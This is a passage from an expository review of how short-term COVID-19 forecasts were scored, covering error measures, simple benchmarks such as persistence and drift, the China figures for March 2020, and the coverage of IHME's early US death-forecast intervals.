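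*Bridging the Covid-19 Data and the Epidemiological Model* (2023), a study of the United States up to March 2022, was also retrospective, but it came closer to real-time conditions because each forecast used the version of the data public on that day. Its SIRD model (an SIR model with a separate group for deaths) updates the transmission, recovery and death rates daily. The study compared this model with versions that had constant rates, fitted to the last 30, 45 or 60 days.

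The scores are ratios of root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared error). A ratio shows only which model did better, so the scores cannot go into a table of percentages. For daily confirmed cases, the model with changing rates beat all its competitors at horizons of up to 15 days. For deaths, its next-day advantage over the constant-rate versions fitted to the last 30 or 45 days was not statistically significant, but it beat them at horizons of more than ten days. A next-day test alone would have missed this longer-term difference.

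### The choice of dates and regions

Errors varied so much between dates that a model's reported average could depend on which dates the modellers chose to include. Liu and colleagues report an average absolute error of 1.70 percent for their SEIRD model, based on five places (Wuhan, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang) and three dates. The average was 2.7 percent for 3 February, 2.3 percent for 14 February and 0.05 percent for 25 February. Without 25 February, the overall average would have been 2.5 percent. Adding two more dates from late February with similarly low errors could have lowered it to about 1 percent.

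*Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19* (2020) found a similar pattern in a much wider test, refitting an SEIRD model and two simpler models every day from 22 January to 22 June 2020 for many countries. Errors were larger and more erratic early in an outbreak, when there were few cases. A study that starts scoring late therefore tends to report smaller errors. Shapiro and colleagues started their analysis of each state once cases were rising steadily, which was reasonable because an SIR model can't be fitted without some cases. But their averages also include the summer, when a day's new cases were a much smaller share of the cumulative count than in March.

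The average also depends on which regions it includes. Liu and colleagues averaged five places, leaving out Hong Kong and Taiwan, which had the largest errors on 25 February. But including every region would not have made the average more informative. Tibet had one case on both dates and Macau had ten, so each would have contributed a perfect forecast and counted as much as Hubei, which had 64,786 cases. In Taiwan, by contrast, missing two cases out of 30 produced an error of 6.7 percent.

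## What a small percentage error shows: the choice of count and of benchmark

The forecasts for Tibet were perfect, but repeating the previous day's count of one case would have been just as accurate. Forecasters call a simple rule like this a benchmark. A model's error is hard to interpret without the benchmark's error for the same count on the same days, and both errors depend on the measure used.

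### Measures of error

If $y_t$ is the reported count on day $t$ and $\hat y_t$ the forecast, the absolute percentage error is

$$\text{APE}_t = 100 \times \frac{|\hat y_t - y_t|}{y_t}$$

and the MAPE is its average over all the days scored. It is easy to understand, but it has no value on a day with zero reported cases and can become huge when there are only a few. It also treats high and low forecasts differently. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a forecaster who wants a low MAPE should err on the low side. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale removes this imbalance.

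The root mean squared error is in cases or deaths instead of percent:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\hat y_t - y_t\right)^2}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging, which gives large misses extra weight. Three misses of 10 cases and one of 100 have an average of 32.5 but an RMSE of 51, so a single reporting backlog can dominate the score. RMSE is also measured in cases, so errors from large and small countries are not comparable.

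Skill is the improvement over a benchmark:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

Here $E$ can be any average error. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the benchmark, and negative for a worse one. A modeller can get a high score by choosing a poor benchmark, and the score is unstable when the benchmark is almost exactly right.

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, Satwani and Mishra (2026) forecast daily cases in India from 30 July 2022 to 9 March 2023. Their SEIR model had a MAPE of 100 percent, the same as forecasting zero cases every day. Adding a machine-learning correction raised the MAPE to 1,021 percent but lowered the RMSE from 5,699 to 4,958 cases, presumably because the corrected model was closer when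 there were many cases and far too high when there were few. Neither model was useful, but a reader who saw only the MAPE would have preferred the SEIR model, which forecast almost no cases.

### Persistence, drift and the same day last week

The persistence benchmark repeats the last reported value, whatever the horizon. The drift benchmark adds the recent daily change $d$ for each of the $h$ days in the horizon:

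$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T + h\,d$$

In the simplest version, $d$ is the change between the last two reports. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) applies drift to daily new cases and estimates $d$ from recent data.

Neither rule accounts for weekly patterns in reporting. If a country reports 1,000 new cases every day except Sunday, when it reports 600, persistence is 67 percent too high on Sunday and 40 percent too low on Monday. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same weekday a week earlier, would be exactly right. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026) includes this rule among its benchmarks and describes such methods as often "surprisingly competitive".

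Drift for the cumulative count gives the same forecast as persistence for the daily new count, which is that tomorrow will bring as many new cases as today. Persistence for the cumulative count is a much weaker benchmark. It forecasts no new cases, so a model of a growing epidemic should beat it easily.

### China on 3 March 2020

The last forecast that Chen and colleagues published for China shows how much the choice of count matters. For 3 March, the day after their data ended, they forecast 27,433 active cases and 52,785 recoveries and deaths. These add up to 80,218 cumulative cases, which implies 67 new cases on top of the 80,151 reported for 2 March.

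The National Health Commission's *March 4* (2020) gives the outcome as 80,270 cumulative cases, including 119 new ones, and 2,981 deaths. CGTN's *119 new cases, 38 more deaths reported on Chinese mainland* (2020) reports 49,856 recoveries, 2,652 of them that day. This leaves 27,433 active cases, which matches the figure in Yang's *119 new confirmed coronavirus cases on mainland* (2020). Calculating drift also requires the counts for 1 March. China Daily's *March 2*, a copy of the Commission's briefing, gives 80,026 cumulative cases, 202 new cases and 32,652 active cases.

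The table shows each forecast for 3 March, with its percentage error in brackets. A minus sign means that the forecast was too low.

| Count | Reported 2 March | Reported 3 March | Model | Persistence | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 80,151 | 80,270 | 80,218 (−0.06%) | 80,151 (−0.15%) | 80,276 (+0.01%) |
| Active | 30,004 | 27,433 | 27,433 (0%) | 30,004 (+9.4%) | 27,356 (−0.3%) |
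| Recovered or dead | 50,147 | 52,837 | 52,785 (−0.10%) | 50,147 (−5.1%) | 52,920 (+0.16%) |
| Daily new | 125 | 119 | 67 (−44%) | 125 (+5%) | 48 (−60%) |

The model missed 52 of the 119 new cases. This is an error of 44 percent on the daily new count and 0.06 percent on the cumulative count. The cumulative error is smaller because it divides the same 52 cases by all cases to date, of which only about 0.15 percent were new that day. To overshoot the cumulative count by 3 percent, a forecaster would have had to predict more than 2,500 new cases, 21 times the actual number.

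The forecast of active cases was exactly right even though both rates behind it were wrong. The forecast implies a transmission rate β of 0.0022 and a removal rate γ of 0.0879, while the reported counts give 0.0040 and 0.0897. Both rates were too low by the same amount, so the errors cancelled out. The exact match may have been luck. But Chen and colleagues printed the forecast as a label on a graph, in a version of the paper that appeared after 3 March, so they may have confused it with the reported count. In that case, the implied forecast of 67 new cases would be wrong too.

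The model's skill on the cumulative count was 0.56 against persistence and −7.7 against drift. Neither figure is strong evidence about the model, because a single day is far too short a test. Drift was off by only 6 cases because the number of new cases had hardly changed. It would have been off by 77 cases a day earlier and by 371 on 1 March, when new cases fell from 573 to 202. (The count for 29 February is in the National Health Commission's *March 1* (2020).) The table gives the size of the benchmarks' errors on all three days.

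| Date | Cumulative, persistence | Cumulative, drift | Active, persistence | Active, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.25% | 0.46% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 March | 0.16% | 0.10% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 March | 0.15% | 0.01% | 9.4% | 0.3% |

Persistence forecast the cumulative count well because that count was almost flat, but it forecast the active count badly because active cases were falling by more than 2,500 a day as patients recovered. A model with an error of 3 percent for active cases in early March would have been about three times as accurate as persistence. It would still have been less accurate than drift, which needs only two subtractions and would have had an error below 2 percent on each of these days.

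Drift was a poor forecast of the daily new count, because one day's change in a small, noisy number is a poor predictor of the next day's change. For 2 March it would have predicted minus 169 new cases, by repeating the previous day's drop of 371.

### Faster growth in February

Persistence was much easier to beat in early February. The Commission reported 3,887 new cases on 4 February, and the cumulative count reached 44,653 on 11 February. If every day from 5 to 11 February had at least the 2,015 new cases reported on the 11th, the cumulative count on 4 February was at most about 30,500, and persistence would have been at least 12.7 percent too low that day. Few patients had recovered by then, so the active count was growing at a similar rate.

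Chen and colleagues report an error within 3 percent for active cases that day, roughly a quarter of the benchmark's error or less. It is less clear whether their method also beat drift, since they give no errors for either benchmark. If new cases had been 20 percent lower on 3 February than on 4 February, the drift forecast would have been about 780 cases too low, an error of at least 2.5 percent of the cumulative count.

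By 12 February the active count had almost stopped growing. Without the clinically diagnosed cases that Hubei added that day, it would have risen from 38,800 to about 39,200, and persistence would have been only 1 percent too low. For the cumulative count, also without those cases, persistence would have been 3.9 percent too low and drift 0.4 percent too high. Three weeks later, persistence did far better on the cumulative count than on the active count. So no single benchmark is right for a given series throughout an epidemic. The active count is easy to forecast around its peak, when new cases and recoveries balance, which is also when people most want to know whether the peak has come.

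The SEIRD model of Liu and colleagues beat both benchmarks on 13 February, the day after the case definition changed. Its forecast of the cumulative count was 1 percent too low, while persistence would have been 6.3 percent too low. Drift would have been 17 percent too high, because it would have added another 15,151 cases. But anyone who knew why the count had jumped would have left the jump out of a forecast, so drift was an easy benchmark to beat that day.

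### One forecast scored on three counts

*Mathematical and Computer Modeling of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Bulgaria* shows the same effect over longer horizons, in two SEIR forecasts of two weeks each. Its error measure is similar to an RMSE divided by the typical size of the count.

| Week forecast, 2020 | Active | Daily | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 April | 2.6% | 19.7% | 2.6% |
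| 27 April – 3 May | 5.2% | 33.3% | 2.3% |
| 29 June – 5 July | 15.9% | 53.7% | 2.2% |
| 6–12 July | 56.4% | 142.8% | 1.6% |

In the last of these weeks, the model forecast far too many active cases, and its error on daily cases was larger than the count itself. But its error on recoveries was the smallest in the table, so a paper that reported only recoveries would have made the model appear to be improving.

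Dividing the error by the day's or week's increase instead of the cumulative total avoids part of this problem. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023) did this in one of its tests of US death forecasts. By that measure, the error for China's cumulative count on 3 March is 44 percent, the same as for new cases.

### Simple benchmarks against forecasting teams at one week

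Most tests that compare many forecasters with a benchmark start at a one-week horizon and cover a period after the early outbreak. Coroneo and colleagues examined forecasts of cumulative US deaths for 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021. Eight teams had submitted forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) every week, and five of them used some form of compartmental model. The study also included the CDC's ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts.

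The benchmark was a parabola,

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2$$

fitted to the last five weekly totals and extended forward. (The β's here are ordinary coefficients and have nothing to do with transmission.) If the parabola turned downwards, the benchmark repeated the latest total, since cumulative deaths should not fall. It works like drift but also allows the weekly increase to grow or shrink steadily.

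The table shows the average error, measured in deaths. "Best team" is whichever of the eight had the smallest average in that column, so nobody could have picked it in advance.

| Forecast | June–Oct, 1 week | June–Oct, 4 weeks | Nov–March, 1 week | Nov–March, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 654 | 6,541 | 2,415 | 15,132 |
| CDC ensemble | 945 | 1,899 | 4,943 | 9,422 |
| Best team | 1,034 | 2,512 | 4,260 | 7,797 |

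In one-week forecasts, the parabola had a smaller average error than the ensemble and every team in both periods. More than 100,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by June, so the ensemble's average miss of 945 deaths was less than 1 percent of the cumulative count, even though it was 44 percent larger than the parabola's.

At four weeks the order reversed. Between June and October, the parabola's four-week error was ten times its one-week error, while the ensemble's was only twice as large. A small error in the parabola's curvature matters little over a week, but the forecast error it causes grows with the square of the horizon. Models that limit how fast deaths can change have an advantage at longer horizons.

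Coroneo and colleagues also tested whether these differences were larger than chance would produce. Because each period had only 20 weeks, they used a version of the Diebold–Mariano test adapted to small samples. Several teams' forecasts were significantly worse than the parabola's at one week ahead. The ensemble's were significantly better at three and four weeks ahead in the first period, but not in the second, when all errors were larger and more variable.

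The ensemble did poorly at one week mostly because its forecasts tended to be too low. Over the full 40 weeks they were too low by 2,754 deaths on average, nearly as much as their average miss in either direction, about 2,944. The parabola, which starts from the most recent totals, was on average only 98 deaths too high. The teams could perhaps have closed much of the gap by correcting for their recent misses, without changing how their models represented the epidemic. A one-week score therefore partly measures how closely forecasters tie their models to the latest data.

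Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, used an even simpler benchmark. Their "Euler" forecast, named after a step-by-step method for solving differential equations, takes the latest weekly number of deaths and adds the latest weekly change for each week ahead. This is a drift forecast of weekly deaths, except that they first smooth the series to keep noise from distorting the change, and without the added change it would be a persistence forecast.

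The table shows their total errors, in deaths, for forecasts made one week ahead. The European forecasts cover the EU, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association countries, and the ensemble for Europe is the European CDC's.

| Place and period | Official ensemble | Euler | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2020 – June 2021 | 52,885 | 49,925 | 52,660 |
| US, updated to January 2022 | 84,870 | 93,645 | 94,108 |
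| Europe, May 2021 – January 2022 | 30,942 | 28,769 | 30,353 |

The three methods were within about 11 percent of one another in every row. In the first US period, persistence was as good as an ensemble that drew on the work of more than 65 research groups. At four weeks, the ensemble's total error over that period was about 35 percent smaller than Euler's. In the updated US data, Euler was closer in only 16 percent of cases.

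The European result is less clear than it looks from the totals. Euler was closer than the ensemble in only 36 percent of weeks, so its lower total error must have come from a few weeks with large differences. The article's discussion also states that the European ensemble had the lower total error, which contradicts the figures in its results. The smoothing strength differed greatly between the three comparisons (10, 100,000 and 10,000). Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher report that their results did not depend much on this choice, and persistence, which has no setting to tune, did almost as well.

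### When the benchmark has newer data than the model

A comparison can also unfairly favor the benchmark. Satwani and Mishra found that persistence beat their SEIR model, two hybrids of SEIR and machine learning, and a pure machine-learning model in India, the United States, Italy and Japan. Persistence had a MAPE of 3.9 to 6.8 percent, compared with 57 to 100 percent for the SEIR model. All the differences were statistically significant.

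But the two forecasts had very different horizons. The persistence forecast used each day's true count to predict the next day's. The SEIR model received no data after 29 July 2022 and forecast the following 223 days using the last transmission rate it had estimated. The comparison shows that a fixed transmission rate cannot predict new waves over seven months, but it provides almost no evidence of how an SEIR model refitted every day would compare with persistence.

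The way they smoothed the data also helped persistence. They scored all the models on a seven-day average centred on the day in question,

$$s_t = \frac{1}{7}\left(x_{t-3} + x_{t-2} + \dots + x_{t+3}\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the daily new count. The averages for consecutive days share six of their seven counts, so the change that persistence misses is only

$$s_t - s_{t-1} = \frac{x_{t+3} - x_{t-4}}{7}$$

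The two remaining counts are exactly a week apart, which also removes most of the weekly reporting cycle. Yesterday's average includes counts from up to two days after the day being forecast, so nobody could have made this forecast in time.

Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, though without a compartmental model. They used ten statistical and machine-learning models to forecast daily cases in Hong Kong from July to December 2022, up to 14 days ahead. Persistence did well for the current day, but its accuracy fell quickly at longer horizons. Averaged over all horizons, each of the ten models had a lower RMSE than persistence, but only by 2 to 3 percent.

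Xiong and colleagues then forecast the effective reproduction number by carrying forward its most recent real-time estimate. This was the worst method at every horizon, including the current day, and the best alternatives had less than half its error for the current day and the next. Recent estimates of the reproduction number are unreliable because many of the people infected in the past week or two are not yet in the case counts. A forecast that repeats the latest count can therefore be very accurate even when the latest estimate of transmission is poor.

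### Transmission models that beat simple benchmarks

Transmission models have also beaten simple benchmarks at short horizons. In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, Bhatia, Parag and colleagues evaluated weekly forecasts of daily deaths that they had published in real time for 81 countries from 8 March to 29 November 2020. They combined three models that estimate the recent reproduction number and use it to forecast the coming week. These models derive future deaths from the rate at which infected people infect others, as SIR models do, but they are not SIR models.

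One benchmark used the average of the last ten days as its forecast for every day of the week, and the other extended a straight line fitted to those ten days. The table shows how often the transmission models had a smaller error than the benchmarks.

| Phase of the epidemic | Better than ten-day average | Better than straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely growing | 74.4% of weeks | 79.6% of weeks |
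| Definitely decreasing | 76.8% of weeks | 90.8% of weeks |

The ten-day average is a weak benchmark in these phases because it lags behind the trend. If deaths grow by 5 percent a day, it is about a third too low by the middle of the forecast week. The straight line is a better benchmark because it can follow a trend. It may have done badly because a slope fitted to ten days of deaths picks up the weekly reporting cycle. A parabola fitted to weekly totals, like the one that outperformed the American teams, would probably have been harder to beat.

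The transmission models did much worse when the trend was unclear. The ten-day average had a smaller error than the models in 69.3 percent of weeks classed as "likely growing" and 75.3 percent of those classed as "indeterminate". Bhatia and colleagues assigned these classes using their own estimates of the reproduction number, so the models did well mainly when they gave a confident estimate of the trend's direction. A health department can check how confident that estimate is before deciding whether to rely on the forecast.

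Their average relative error was 0.4, so a typical simulated forecast was off by about 40 percent of the deaths reported. The CDC ensemble's error was far smaller, at less than 1 percent of cumulative US deaths, but daily deaths in 81 countries are much harder to forecast than one large cumulative total. The models with the 40 percent error beat both of their benchmarks in most weeks of clear growth or decline, while the ensemble was less accurate than a parabola one week ahead.

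## Whether the stated uncertainty was right: next-day death forecasts for US states

An average error describes how far past forecasts were from the reported counts, but a hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free tomorrow also needs to know how far off the latest forecast might be. Forecasters express this with a prediction interval, such as "40 to 60 deaths, with 95 percent probability". An early test of next-day intervals, in spring 2020, used forecasts of daily deaths in US states. The model that produced them had no compartments at first, but compartmental modellers can also make the main mistake found in its intervals.

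### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Over many forecasts, 95 percent intervals should contain about 95 percent of outcomes. If they contain far fewer, the forecaster was overconfident. Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, because an interval of zero to a million deaths for every state would contain every outcome but be useless as a forecast.

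Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a score that takes both into account. Suppose an interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and is meant to contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$ (so α is 0.05 for a 95 percent interval). Its interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

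The first term is the width. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval, and they grow with the distance of the miss. For a 95 percent interval, each death outside adds 40 points. The weighted interval score combines $K$ intervals with the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

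Lower scores are better. For a forecast with no intervals, the score is the absolute error. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hide their doubts.

For example, two forecasters might both expect 50 deaths but give different 95 percent intervals, one from 40 to 60 and the other from 20 to 80.

| Reported deaths | Absolute error of both | Score, 40 to 60 | Score, 20 to 80 |
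|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 75 | 25 | 18.7 | 9.3 |

If the count is 75, the narrow interval's score is its width of 20 plus a penalty of 40 × 15 = 600, or 620. The weighted score is (12.5 + 0.025 × 620)/1.5 = 18.7. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrow interval would have the better average score as long as 75 deaths occurred on fewer than one day in 15.

### A fitted curve without compartments

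The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of daily deaths for every US state in late March 2020. White House officials cited them at press conferences within days. The first model was a fitted curve, not a compartmental model. It assumed that daily deaths would rise and fall roughly in the shape of a bell:

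$$\lambda(t) = \kappa\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\omega}{2}(t-\mu)^2\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of deaths per day at the peak, $\mu$ is the day of the peak, and $\omega$ determines how steeply deaths rise and fall. No part of the formula represents susceptible or infected people. IHME estimated the day of the peak partly from the dates of school closures, stay-at-home orders and similar measures. At first, Wuhan was its only example of how long deaths take to peak after such measures, according to an IHME update reprinted by the local news site Manchester Ink Link as *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*.

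IHME staff later listed the versions in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The institute used the curve for forecasts released from 25 March to 29 April. On 4 May it switched to a hybrid that fitted a curve and then an SEIR model. On 29 May it replaced the curve with a more flexible function relating deaths to cases, and kept the SEIR model.

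### How often the intervals contained the reported deaths

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's 95 percent intervals with the daily deaths Johns Hopkins University reported for each state. IHME updated its forecasts irregularly, so next-day forecasts were available for only 11 days. The table gives the percentage of locations whose reported deaths were inside, below or above the interval.

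| Day forecast, 2020 | Inside | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 March | 27 | 47 | 26 |
| Tuesday 31 March | 33 | 16 | 51 |
| Wednesday 1 April | 24 | 37 | 39 |
| Thursday 2 April | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| Saturday 4 April | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| Wednesday 8 April | 82 | 14 | 4 |
| Monday 13 April | 84 | 14 | 2 |
| Friday 17 April | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday 28 April | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Wednesday 29 April | 94 | 0 | 6 |
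| Saturday 2 May | 45 | 47 | 8 |

On the first four days, the death counts in 51 to 76 percent of locations fell outside the 95 percent intervals, when only 5 percent should have. (The article's discussion gives 49 to 73 percent, which does not match its table.) Many counts were below the intervals on Monday and above them on Tuesday, possibly because of weekend reporting delays.

Coverage was sometimes worse at shorter horizons. For 31 March, it was 45 percent two days ahead and 33 percent one day ahead. For 1 April, it fell from 43 percent three days ahead to 37 percent two days ahead and 24 percent one day ahead. For 2 April, however, coverage was between 44 and 50 percent at all four horizons.

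Marchant and colleagues interpret this as forecasts becoming less accurate as the day approached, but coverage can fall even while the central forecasts improve. Intervals are usually narrower at shorter horizons. If random variation in the daily count causes most of the error, the error barely shrinks as the horizon shortens, and the narrower interval misses the reported count more often.

They also compared the errors of the one-day and two-day forecasts for the 25 locations where deaths on 31 March exceeded the next-day interval. The errors were almost perfectly correlated ($R^2$ = 96 percent), so they concluded that an extra day of data had hardly helped in these places. But some correlation was inevitable, because both errors are differences from the same reported count, and the comparison included only places where that count was surprisingly high.

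### Why the first intervals were too narrow

Woody, Tec and colleagues (2020), in *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US*, identified a statistical mistake in IHME's original method. IHME fitted its curve to the logarithm of cumulative deaths by a form of least squares, then calculated the uncertainty with a standard formula that assumes the errors on successive days are independent. But errors in cumulative counts carry over from one day to the next. If 30 more people than expected die on Monday and Tuesday's deaths are as expected, the total is still 30 too high on Tuesday.

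The algebra is short. If $C_t$ is the cumulative count and $y_{t+1}$ the next day's deaths, then $C_{t+1} = C_t + y_{t+1}$ and

$$\text{cov}(C_t, C_{t+1}) = \text{var}(C_t) + \text{cov}(C_t, y_{t+1})$$

The variance is positive, so the covariance could be zero only if excess deaths tended to be followed the next day by a shortfall of exactly the right size. If the daily deviations are independent and equally variable, the correlation between consecutive totals is $\sqrt{t/(t+1)}$, or 0.98 after 20 days. Taking logarithms of the totals does not remove this correlation.

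As a simplified example, suppose daily deaths vary independently around a constant average for 20 days, and a modeller estimates that average by fitting a straight line through zero to the cumulative count. The estimate's true standard error is 0.24 times the day-to-day standard deviation, only slightly more than the 0.22 for the plain average of the daily counts. But a formula that assumes independent errors gives about 0.03, so the stated interval is roughly nine times too narrow.

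King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014) had warned about this during the West African Ebola epidemic, in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted an SEIR model separately to weekly cases and to cumulative cases. Both fits gave roughly correct estimates of the basic reproduction number on average, but with cumulative cases the 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25 percent of the time.

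King and colleagues give two further reasons for the false precision. Cumulative curves are smooth, which makes the data look less noisy than they are. Their model was also deterministic, so it did not account for chance in who infects whom, and its uncertainty grew too slowly with the forecast horizon. A compartmental model fitted to cumulative COVID-19 cases could therefore have very small next-day errors and still give badly overconfident intervals. King and colleagues recommended never fitting models to cumulative data.

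IHME's intervals were probably also too narrow because they reflected uncertainty about the average number of deaths but not the variation of the reported number around that average. *Appendix B* (2020), the institute's technical description of its method, calls the simulated curves behind the intervals "random realizations of the mean function". If a forecaster knew that a state averaged exactly four deaths a day, an interval for the mean would have no width. Under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model of random counts, the daily number would still be between one and eight on about 96 percent of days.

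### IHME's wider intervals in April

IHME changed its method on 5 April, three days before the date of the first report by Marchant and colleagues. In its update, IHME called the new approach "more rigorous" and explained that the intervals would now reflect how well the model had predicted data withheld from it.

According to *Appendix B*, IHME fitted the model to the first few days of a location's data, forecast the remaining days and recorded the errors, then repeated this with more and more days of data. It pooled the errors from all locations and calculated their standard deviation for each combination of forecast horizon and amount of data. IHME still fitted the curve to cumulative deaths, but it measured these errors in the logarithm of daily deaths, where it expected them to be less correlated.

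For a location with 20 days of data, the standard deviation was 0.40 one day ahead. This implies a 95 percent interval from 0.46 to 2.2 times the forecast, or 23 to 110 deaths for a forecast of 50. Ten days ahead, the standard deviation was 0.54, about a third larger. It grew this slowly partly because IHME averaged over neighbouring horizons, so the next-day figure included errors from forecasts up to at least six days ahead. The averaging probably made next-day intervals wider than next-day errors alone would justify.

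The change can be seen in the national forecasts for 16 April, the expected peak. The 2 April release predicted 2,644 deaths for that day, with a range of 1,216 to 4,136. The 5 April release predicted 3,130, with a range of 1,282 to 7,703. The width of the range grew from 1.1 to 2.1 times the forecast. Marchant and colleagues also measured the ranges at each state's forecast peak and found a similar widening across states.

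Coverage was between 74 and 100 percent for all the April versions at horizons of one to four days. Marchant and colleagues calculated that anything below 88 percent was too low to be due to chance. The next-day forecasts for 4, 8 and 13 April failed this test. The test treats states as independent, but most of the misses on each of those days were in the same direction, so the evidence is weaker than it seems.

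The central forecasts did not improve. To compare them, Marchant and colleagues transformed the absolute percentage error $|x|$ into

$$\text{LAPE} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|x|}}$$

This is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit, though they call it a logit. A perfect forecast has a value of 0.5, and the value approaches 1 as the error grows. If $x$ is expressed as a fraction, an error of 50 percent becomes 0.62 and an error of 200 percent becomes 0.88. The transformation lets them include states that reported no deaths, where an ordinary percentage error is undefined or infinite, but it makes very large errors look similar.

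The median next-day value was higher (worse) on 4 and 13 April than on other days. Four-day-ahead values did not differ significantly between dates (p = 0.40). The forecasts tended to be too high in early April and too low from 17 April until the end of the month. The new intervals could not correct for such a tendency, because IHME used the spread of the past errors but not their average. Coverage in April therefore improved mostly because the intervals were wider. They reflected the uncertainty more accurately, but Marchant and colleagues doubted that intervals this wide could guide policy.

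### The revision of early May

Coverage fell to 45 percent for 2 May, the day that Marchant and colleagues label as a major model update. The updated version almost certainly included the SEIR component, because IHME (2020) announced on 4 May that its US forecasts were "starting today" based on a hybrid with a disease transmission model, and Friedman and colleagues list no new version between 29 April and 4 May. If it did, IHME did not publish the "next-day" forecast for 2 May until 4 May.

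The older model's forecasts for 2 May, made four days ahead, had a coverage of 88 percent. Both versions were tested against the same reported deaths, so unusually noisy data cannot explain why the newer one did so much worse despite forecasting fewer days ahead.

IHME changed how it prepared the data at the same time as it added compartments, so this does not show that the compartments made the intervals worse. It replaced each cumulative count with a three-day moving average and repeated the smoothing ten times, so each value could draw on counts from up to ten days before and after. Intervals for a smooth trend should be narrower than intervals for daily reports. Marchant and colleagues report that IHME was interested in the general trend rather than daily variation, but they point out that a hospital has to cope with the actual number of patients, not an average over as many as 20 days.

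Marchant and colleagues also conclude that the May version systematically forecast too many deaths. In the same release, reported deaths fell below the interval in 59 percent of locations on 3 May and 71 percent on 4 May. On 5 May they fell below it in only 25 percent and above it in 20 percent. The first three forecast days, 2 to 4 May, were a Saturday, a Sunday and a Monday, when delayed reporting often lowers US death counts. One weekend is not enough to tell whether the model was biased or failed to account for this weekly reporting pattern.

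### How much of the error was reporting noise

Daily deaths in a single state are hard to forecast even with a perfect model. If a state averages four deaths a day and the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a forecast of four will miss by 1.6 deaths on average, or 39 percent of the mean. For a state averaging 100, the average miss is about 8 percent. Reporting delays and corrections add to the error. Friedman and colleagues scored weekly and cumulative deaths instead of daily ones to reduce the effect of such fluctuations.

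In *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared five sources of daily deaths in New York State from March to June 2020 and found substantial differences. One of the two Johns Hopkins series had a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of corrections to earlier counts. Whether a forecast was judged correct could therefore depend on which source was used.

Noise is a poor excuse for low coverage, even when it explains a large point error, because forecasters can widen their intervals to allow for it. Woody and colleagues did this in their curve model for the University of Texas, which they fitted to daily deaths, allowing for more variation than a Poisson distribution and including a weekend effect. In a test on 13 days of withheld data from all states, their 95 percent intervals contained 98.4 percent of the reported counts. Their average error was 13.2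 deaths a day, compared with 22.8 for IHME's model.

The Texas model did less well in New York, where Chin and colleagues tested it along with IHME's model and two others. They scored each model against the data its developers had used. The table shows the percentage of reported counts that fell outside the 95 percent intervals of every model except IHME's.

| Model | Type | 1 day ahead | 14 days ahead |
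|---|---|---|---|
| Youyang Gu, before 1 May | SEIR | 44.8 | 48.3 |
| Youyang Gu, from 1 May | SEIR | 28.6 | 13.6 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Growth model | 40.0 | 9.1 |
| University of Texas | Fitted curve | 14.6 | 67.5 |

Youyang Gu's SEIR model, the only one of the four that was compartmental from the start, also gave next-day intervals that were far too narrow, so overconfidence was not limited to IHME or to fitted curves.

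Next-day coverage was a poor guide to coverage two weeks ahead. The Los Alamos intervals missed 40 percent of next-day counts but only 9.1 percent at 14 days, presumably because they were too narrow for the daily noise at first and widened for later days. The Texas model had the best next-day coverage in the table and the worst at 14 days, when it tended to forecast too few deaths.

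## How error grows with the horizon

Two models with the same next-day error can have very different errors a month ahead. The difference depends largely on whether a model repeats the same error on every day of the forecast, which makes the errors accumulate. Next-day scores don't measure this accumulation because each next-day forecast starts from a newly reported count.

### How daily errors accumulate

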